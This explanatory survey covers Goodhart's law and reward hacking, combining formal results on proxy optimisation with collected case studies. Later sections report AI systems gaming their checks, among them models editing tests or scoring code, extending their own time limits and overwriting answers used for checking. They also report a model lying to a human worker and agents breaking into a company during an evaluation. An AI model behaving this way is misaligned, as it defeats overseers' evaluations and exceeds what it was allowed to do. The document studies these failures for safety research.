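|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Between x = 1 and x = 5, every rise in the proxy also raises the true value, so a designer who tested the proxy only in that range would always see the two rise together. Beyond 5, y is scarcer than x, and a unit of y is worth more than another unit of x. Moving the last unit from y to x adds 0.16 to the true value through x and subtracts 1 through y. The agent still moves it because the proxy does not include y.

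Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but raising any attribute uses up some of a limited shared resource. A robot gradually changes the world to maximise a fixed proxy that counts fewer than L attributes. If the world settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resource to raise a counted one.

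The main theorem also requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then leaves utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise the proxy score further by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a counted one. Every state with a score that high therefore has utility below u, and a robot that optimises fully must eventually reach such states.

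In the ten-unit example, the loss stops at 3.16 because y cannot fall below zero and having no y lowers the true value by only a finite amount. If the true value were ln x + ln y, it would fall from 3.2 at x = y = 5 to −2.3 at y = 0.01 and −6.9 at y = 0.0001, with no lower bound, as the theorem predicts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, with equal weight. As the service optimises the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls towards 14.1, below where it started, as revenue and engagement approach 7.07 and the other two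 approach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

The theorem describes a robot that optimises an unchanging proxy to the limit. It does not show that moderate optimisation is harmful, and in both examples the early gains are real. The theorem also assumes that every attribute draws on the same limited resources from the start. If a badly tuned engine wastes both fuel and time, optimising a proxy that counts only time could save both until the waste is gone.

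### Selecting the luckiest scores

An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many options tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose the true values V of a large number of candidate controllers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. If X has the same normal distribution, controllers that score U have an average true value of U/2. On average, half of a high score is error, but a higher score still indicates a better controller.

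Now suppose that 99 per cent of the scores are exactly right, and that a fault adds an error of at least 1 to each of the rest. The chance that this error exceeds x is 1/x². This distribution has a heavy tail, which means roughly that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The table gives the average true value of the controllers that pass a given threshold.

| Proxy score required | Normal noise in every score | Heavy-tailed faults in 1% of scores |
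|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

At the low thresholds, the proxy with occasional faults is the better of the two. But only one controller in 3.5 million deserves a score of 5, while about one in 2,500 has a fault that large. Almost every controller that passes the higher thresholds is therefore an ordinary one with a faulty score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average of all options as the selection threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the selected options end up no worse than average. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, their average true value rises without limit instead.

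They were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. The training usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ P log(P/Q),

where Q is the probability of an output before training, P is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers all outputs. The hope is that the learned reward is accurate enough near the original model.

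With a heavy-tailed error, the penalty may barely restrain training. Suppose the original model produces answers with an error above t with probability 1/t². Training raises this probability to 10/t, which increases the average reward by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The divergence is about 0.08 for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000, where only one answer in 100,000 has changed. The average reward can therefore grow arbitrarily large, with almost no penalty, while the true quality of the answers stays the same. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 for both values of t.

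Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 generated by a chat model, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Mixing the highest-scoring one into 1 per cent of a chat model's answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but a reward can look light-tailed even when its error is not, and later reward models may differ.

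A designer can remove the danger by capping the reward for each answer, because an answer that appears once in 100,000 times can then add almost nothing to the average. Capping only the average does not help. Once the average is near its cap, further training mainly reduces the penalty by returning the model to its original behaviour, except for a few extreme answers.

The reassuring results for light tails require the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this assumption. The ten-unit example violates it too, because beyond x = 5 the agent can raise the proxy only by lowering the true value, even though x is measured without noise.

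### Outside the range where the proxy was checked

A proxy may also fail because its relation to the purpose changes. One example is the settled error on a climb, which keeps falling as the gain approaches instability. A designer might test gains from 0.5 to 2 and find that the score ranks them as drivers do. If the tuning loop then raises the gain to 19, a 2 m/s change in the target makes the controller command an acceleration of 38 m/s², nearly four times gravity, and then reverse it at every reading.

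Her tests were correct, but they could not distinguish "less error is better" from "less error is better up to a gain of about 2". Learned evaluation functions have the same weakness, because many rules fit any finite set of examples and most of them are not the intended one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a vision model that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them and may fail when an insect appears on an unusual background.

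An optimiser is more likely than random selection to find cases where the evaluation function doesn't match the true value, because the highest scores often lie at the extremes of what is possible, and designers usually test in ordinary conditions.

### Defining a proxy that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines reward hacking mathematically. Under its definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that has a higher true value. An unhackable proxy never does this, but it may rank two policies equally when their true values differ.

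This standard is very demanding when the agent may choose at random. Suppose a car can drive at 18, 19 or 20 m/s, and these speeds are truly worth 0, 1 and 3. A proxy that scores them 0, 2 and 3 ranks them correctly. Tossing a coin between 18 and 20 is truly worth 1.5 on average, which is better than the 1 from always driving at 19. But the proxy gives the coin toss an average of 1.5 and driving at 19 a score of 2, so an agent that optimises the proxy picks the worse option.

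| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 19 m/s | 1 | 2 |
| 18 or 20 m/s with equal chance | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy reverses the true ranking. To prevent every such reversal, its score for 19 m/s must be exactly a third of the way from its score for 18 m/s to its score for 20 m/s, which is how the true values are spaced.

The same holds in general, because an expected total weights each reward by how often the agent visits the state and takes the action. If the proxy is not a rescaled copy of the true reward, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, the only unhackable pairs are those in which the two rewards rank all policies identically or one ranks them all as equal. If the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, such as the one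 in the example when the car must keep to a single speed.

Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks two terrible policies in the wrong order, even if no agent would ever adopt either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the policy it leads to is beneficial or harmful.

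*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the optimised policy with a reference policy that the designer already has. Reward hacking occurs if the proxy is correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces, but optimising the proxy leads to a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

The two definitions give different results for the ten-unit example when the reference is x = 1, which has a true value of 4. x is a hackable proxy under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it ranks x = 6 above x = 5 even though x = 5 has the higher true value. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, hacking begins only beyond x = 9, where the true value falls below 4. Between 5 and 9, further optimisation loses some of the earlier gain but leaves the designer better off than at the start. An agent looks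 better by this test when the reference is poor. Marklund and colleagues also object that a single reference gives no scale, so a policy slightly below it counts as hacking just as a disastrous one does.

A short calculation shows why correlation offers protection only near the reference. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Let D be the average squared relative change in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The remainder can contribute at most √D, so

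true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)] / r.

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if D is 1. If D is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the agent may have reduced the true value. The calculation requires finite standard deviations, which the 1/x² faults do not have.

Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising changes in the states an agent visits instead of changes in its actions. A small change in action, such as a slight turn of the wheel, can lead to very different states. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on visited states has the same weakness when errors have heavy tails.

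### Stopping before the peak

In the ten-unit example, an agent that stopped at x = 5 would do no harm. Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when to stop. They represent each policy by a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

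Suppose the true reward points 60 degrees away from the proxy. Inside the solid, the agent can move straight along the proxy, and each unit of movement also gains 0.5 (cos 60°) of true reward. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface. If it turns 50 degrees away from the true reward, each unit still gains 0.64 (cos 50°) on the proxy, but the agent is now moving at 110 degrees to the true reward and loses 0.34 of it per unit. The total true reward therefore rises and then falls, although neither reward has changed.

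A designer who does not know the true reward may still know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. The stopping rule assumes the worst case, so the agent continues only while the angle between its movement and the proxy, plus θ, is less than 90 degrees. In the example, the face turns the agent's movement 50 degrees away from the proxy and θ is 60 degrees. The sum is 110 degrees, so the agent stops at the face. If the face had turned the movement by only 20 degrees, the sum would have been 80 degrees and the agent could have safely continued.

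The rule also stops an agent that the face happens to turn 50 degrees towards the true reward, even though each further unit of movement would have added cos 10°, or about 0.98, to that reward. The designer gives up such gains in return for a guarantee, which can fail if the designer underestimates θ. If θ is really 75 degrees and the designer believes it is 60, the agent may continue after a turn of 20 degrees and lose true reward.

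### Is the loss likely to be catastrophic?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. Maier and colleagues start from three errors in any trained model: it can represent only some of the possible solutions, it learns from a finite sample, and its training stops before finding the best solution. A trained model therefore almost never fully satisfies its objective, and the objective never fully captures what the developer meant.

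Maier and colleagues then draw on work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on how the gap between proxy and goal behaves under strong selection. If the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, optimisation remains useful (benign Goodhart). As the gap's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring options falls to zero (weak Goodhart) or becomes negative (strong Goodhart). In the strong case, more optimisation lowers the true value, in some models without limit. Maier and colleagues consider this a plausible default because people's preferences have many dimensions along which the gap can grow. They add that highly optimised agents would tend to resist correction, and conclude that developers would lose control of them.

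The first step is sound but proves little, since a thermostat that is off by a thousandth of a degree also fails to satisfy its objective exactly. The results on tails hold for particular families of distributions. Nobody knows how heavy the tail of the gap is for a real system, and not knowing is no evidence that it is heavy. The argument also depends on the premise that agents will resist correction, which Maier and colleagues acknowledge some philosophers dispute. As a remedy, they recommend stopping optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, but they also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so a developer cannot tell how large the margin should be.

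*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. The result concerns proxies that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy that counts outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent lowers the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds, and it alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would hardly ever get a change accepted.

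Their theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a safe proxy must contain about the true preferences. In the simplest version, each outcome is independently acceptable with a small probability p, and the agent can bring about any given outcome with a small probability a. The designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify good ones as a contingency plan. This takes roughly 1/a good outcomes, and picking out each of them requires information. For the result to be acceptable with probability v, the proxy needs at least

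(1/a) × [v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))]

bits.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants an even chance of an acceptable result. The bracketed term is about 4, so the proxy needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. A single outcome for the coding agent is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a plan might need millions or billions of them. Whether a safe proxy is practical depends on how rare acceptable and attainable outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

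The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences have patterns. For example, a person who dislikes one blackout dislikes them all. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with independent rewards for different groups. They argue that the multiplier 1/a stays large, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome's attainability is instead independent of the others', the multiplier can fall to almost 1. In a group of 10 million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one.

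Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the proxy contains, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimisation lets an agent do better than one that knows nothing, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it. The negative theorem applies when the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and the agent maximises that proxy perfectly. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens with systems that developers train, stop early and then deploy unchanged.

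Any such argument needs a definition of catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues reject the best possible result as a yardstick, because an agent can fall short of it and still be useful. They also reject the worst possible result, which only a malicious agent would aim for. They use two other reference values. The baseline value B is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value O is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

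V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

In one example, people have moved the state of a small grid world close to a place they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 7.5 has caused a catastrophe of degree 0.04, comparable to a robot knocking over a vase. An agent that lowers it to 3.9 has undone half of what people had achieved.

Marklund and colleagues argue informally that the orthogonal value is terrible in the video game Minecraft. A program of 12 symbols can fill the world with random blocks or with air, but it almost certainly cannot describe a city with parks. The definition provides a scale and does not predict what any agent will do. They had at first used a different lower reference, the result of a highly competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal, but gave it up because its validity depended on what such an agent would achieve, which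 is not obvious.

### When an imperfect proxy does no harm

Omitting a quantity from the evaluation function does no harm if the agent can't lower that quantity, or if an equal gain always offsets the loss. If the true value in the ten-unit example were x + y, moving units from y to x would leave it at 10. The condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem excludes this case when the quantities have no lower limit, because x could then rise and y fall forever while their total stayed at 10.

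Setting a minimum for the omitted quantity can also be enough to keep the true value close to its maximum. If the original agent must leave at least 4 units for y, it stops at x = 6, where the true value is 4.45, 0.02 below the best. The designer needs to know that y matters, but not the exact trade-off between x and y.

A proxy may also be harmless because the agent has few options. If the agent can choose only x = 1, 3 or 5, it chooses 5, which also has the highest true value of the three. If it can also choose x = 10, it does so, and the true value falls to 3.16, though the proxy is the same. A proxy that worked for a weaker agent may therefore fail once a stronger agent has more options.

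Noise does little harm if extreme true values are much more common than extreme errors. Suppose the chance that an option's true value exceeds x is 1/x², and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. One option in 25 is then worth more than 5, while an error that large occurs once in 3.5 million. An option that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly exceptional, and the more options the agent searches, the better its choice.

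A small test may not reveal which of these cases applies. If 1 per cent of scores have heavy-tailed faults, the chance that any of 100 controllers has a fault above 5 is about 4 per cent. A designer who checks 100 scores by hand will probably find them accurate or nearly so. An agent that searches a million controllers will find about 400 with faults above 5, and will choose one of those controllers.

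## What trained systems have done with imprecise evaluation functions

Researchers have recorded many cases in which a trained system scored well on its evaluation function but failed its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Not all of the surprises were failures; one account, for example, concerns AlphaGo's Move 37.

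Such stories usually circulate by word of mouth, so Dharna and colleagues asked the people who had done the work for their accounts, both through a post on social media and by approaching some researchers directly. Sixteen of the accounts contain new first-hand material, and ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The evidence is therefore testimony and published records, not repeated experiments.

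In a well-known safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, by claiming to have poor eyesight. According to the record of the test, the model came up with the lie itself, but the researchers suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and typed in the messages. News reports had wrongly suggested that the model came up with the whole plan.

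### A flawed score or a loose environment

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the score is flawed, and the agent earns a high score within the intended rules by doing something nobody wanted. In the other, the score may be reasonable, but the environment allows behavior its designers had not considered. Designers usually repair the first kind by changing the score and the second by changing the environment.

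Both kinds occurred in a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, in which a team of agents must defeat an enemy army. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, and the agents learned to let them recover and then damage them again instead of killing the units. The reward broke the rule for shaping that Ng and colleagues proved, because the agents gained from each point of damage but lost nothing when the shield regained it.

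In earlier experiments without this shaping, the agents had found a different shortcut, which was to run outside the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's own computer player, which was fairly good, then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. Whether a case counts as a flawed reward therefore depends partly on which fix the designers choose.

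### Which part was at fault

These failures can be divided more finely by which part of the evaluation function failed. In NetHack, a dungeon game, Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to find the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent earned its reward when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to it. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time on a task that earlier methods had often failed, but without leaving the first level. It hunted, killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees every monster as a randomly chosen one that changes at each step, so eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

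The measure was flawed because it used the display instead of the game's record of the Oracle's location. The car's speedometer had a similar flaw, but its error was constant, whereas the NetHack agent could change what the measure recorded.

Peter Whidden trained an agent to explore the video game Pokémon Red by rewarding it for each screen that differed by more than a set threshold from every screen it had stored. The agent soon left its first room, but then stopped in the starting town at a spot where moving water, flowers and passers-by changed the screen enough to earn rewards. If ten such elements each have four positions, one spot can produce about a million different screens. Novelty was a reasonable measure, but the threshold was too low. After Whidden raised it, the agent explored the rest of the map.

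In a 2002 experiment, a radio receiver scored well as an oscillator because the evaluation function measured its output too briefly. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to configure a real circuit as a 25 kHz oscillator. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. The function rewarded a strong output, the right frequency and a steady rhythm, all measured over 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. One circuit scored almost perfectly, yet on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. A longer measurement would have rejected this circuit, but not one that picked up a steadier signal.

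The fourth case involved a constraint that nobody had written down. A team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an agent to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by controlling its magnetic coils. The agent kept it stable for two seconds, which astonished the physicists, but it used coils that were there for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to use them. The physicists asked the team not to repeat the experiment because they feared it might break the reactor. The team removed those coils from the agent's choices, which was easier than working out how much strain to allow, and retrained it. The agent could still control the plasma.

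These accounts show that such faults occur in very different systems, but not how often. The call was for surprising stories, especially ones that might seem unsafe, so the collection leaves out projects in which the agent did what its designers wanted, and nobody has counted how many projects there were in total. For the same reasons, the collection cannot show whether faulty measures are more common than faulty windows. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", which is a stronger claim than their method supports.

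### Nine faulty rewards

Experiments can include cases in which an imprecise reward causes no problem. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the agents by a true reward that the agents had not received in training.

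| Task and true reward | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short journeys, gentle acceleration | acceleration penalised too little | no |
| Traffic | lane changes penalised too little | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | average speed replaces journey time | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | speed monitored only near a junction | yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic: health, economic and political costs | health cost penalised too little | no |
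| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes, abruptly |
| River Raid, a video game: points, smooth movement | jerky movement penalised too little | no |
| River Raid | penalty for shooting added | no |
| Blood sugar: low cost of treatment | health risk replaces cost | yes, gradually |

Some of these proxies combine the right quantities with the wrong weights. Others measure a different quantity, or measure the right one in only part of the area that matters.

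The third row is the clearest example. The agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway, and its proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 17 m/s. If it waits, the nine travel at 20 m/s and the average over all ten is 18 m/s, so waiting scores higher on the proxy. Over 2 km, each car's journey takes about 118 seconds if the tenth car merges. If it waits for ten minutes, the nine take 100 seconds each and the tenth takes 700, so the average journey time is 160 seconds.

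The change was abrupt because stopping is a different strategy from merging, not a more extreme form of it. A designer who tested networks of increasing size would have seen no sign of the change in the small ones. Pan and colleagues therefore also tried to detect faulty agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

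A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward did little to prevent reward hacking. In most of the tasks, the two were strongly correlated over 30 runs of the same agent, but hacking still occurred. Only the task with average speed had a negative correlation.

Whether an agent has failed can also depend on whose purpose defines the true reward. In the blood-sugar task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of a dangerous episode but used more insulin. With an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, so it counted as a failure for a patient who needed the cheapest care, although a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer it.

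Pan and colleagues wrote all nine rewards to be faulty, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. The more useful result is that agents trained on similar faults behaved very differently. Underweighting lane changes caused harm, but underweighting acceleration did not.

### True score against optimisation

The traffic experiment compares agents of different sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead measured how the true score changes as a single model is optimised further against a learned reward.

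Testing what happens when a language model is optimised against an imprecise reward model normally requires a great many human judgements. To avoid that expense, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Language models were then optimised against a proxy, and their answers were scored with the gold model.

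They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score R, which starts at zero, then closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. The second formula fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

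Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The true score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The proxy score generally keeps rising while the true score falls.

Best-of-n has a natural brake, because its divergence is only

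ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true score then peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question, and the gain is all gone at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by this rapid growth in the number of answers, because each training step starts from the model the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula still predicted the gold score well.

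Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty worked only as a way of stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

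Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline if both the error and the true score are normally distributed, as the example of the controllers with noisy scores showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the range on which they trained the proxy. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where extra length helps.

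Fresh judgements should then postpone the decline. Suppose developers train a new proxy after each of k equal stages, and α and β stay the same. Each stage covers a distance of d/k, so the total is

k × (d/k)[α − β ln(d/k)] = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the start. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and they expected it to fail when the stages become very short.

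Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI once encountered the decline by accident. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team over-optimised a language model against a reward for positive sentiment, and the model then steered every story towards a wedding party. Christiano's explanation was that a weak judge of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding is the safest way to get a high score, however the story begins.

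*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Even without a reward model, these methods still rely on a proxy, because the comparisons stand in for what people want.

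Developers would most like to know in advance how far training can go with a given set of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding a law for its effect, and that later studies have often taken the proxy as given. The gold model also leaves out the error that arises when people prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. A proxy that matched their choices perfectly would reproduce that mistake.

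### Language models that exploit their tests

A language model that writes and runs programs can sometimes change the evaluation itself. The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, had a two-hour limit for each experiment. When one experiment ran over, the system edited its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The designers had stated this constraint, unlike the one in the fusion reactor, but they had put it in code the agent could edit.

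FunSearch uses a language model to write programs for mathematical problems. One of its programs found where the computer stored the correct answer used for checking and changed that answer to make it easier to match.

By 2025, general-purpose models were also behaving this way. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of several developers' models on software and AI research tasks. The purpose was to solve each task, and the evaluation function was the output of METR's scoring code. Some models got very high scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, or by finding an existing answer that the code used to check their work. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make them hard to cheat on.

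When METR asked the models about such strategies, the models disavowed them and could tell that users did not want this behaviour. This rules out one simple explanation, that the models had misunderstood the task, so a better description of the purpose may not be enough. Pihlakas and colleagues similarly found that models drifted away from targets described in their instructions.

Measuring how often models cheat is difficult because somebody has to decide which solutions are honest. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this by changing programming tasks so that the tests contradict the description. For example, the description might specify a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to give 5. A model can pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

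The design measures cheating clearly, but only in the unusual situation where nothing else can succeed. A model that cheats there may work honestly when honest work can succeed. A programmer who found that the description and the test contradicted each other might also assume that the description was out of date and follow the test, so whether a pass shows cheating depends on what the instructions say about conflicts.

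Learning to cheat may also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had given a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also became more likely to deceive and to attempt sabotage in unrelated tests. When the researchers told it during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other behaviour largely disappeared, even though the reward was no more accurate.

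Other repairs have changed the evaluator's input or how it judges that input. The ACES system used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the second included those skills in its labels. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code.

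Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a model give unsafe answers, found prompts that caused its own classifier to mistake safe answers for unsafe ones. After somebody noticed from the output that the high scores were undeserved, Rainbow Teaming replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares answers, which proved harder to fool.

### Whether greater capability makes it worse

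Several results suggest that more capable agents exploit faulty evaluation functions more. Larger networks did so in five of Pan and colleagues' nine cases. Earlier agents trained on the same NetHack task did not discover the hallucination, and the researchers who reported it suspect that their agent did because it explored better. Stronger models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench*. GPT-5.6 Sol's unusually high rate of cheating in METR's tests is consistent with this pattern. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR found that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by learning how the scorer worked.

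But in the other four of Pan and colleagues' cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward. In River Raid, the penalty for shooting was harmless because larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents did exploit a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start. In the version that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training lowered the true reward, but larger networks did not. These two ways of increasing capability therefore gave different results on the same proxy.

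Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was also similar. They had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner. They tested only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. By 2025, models tested by METR were editing their scoring code.

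Learning the intended method can also keep an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. Baker and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Minecraft, first on recordings of people and then by reinforcement learning. Because of a bug, an agent could collect the reward for crafting an item by making the item appear in its inventory without crafting it. An agent trained on a broad range of recordings exploited the bug and could not progress, because the phantom items were useless for making anything else. An agent that had also trained specifically on the first few minutes of play avoided this problem. The researchers think it had learned the basic steps well enough to reach the larger rewards that real tools made possible. This protection depends on the intended method yielding more reward in the end, which was not true of the shields in StarCraft.

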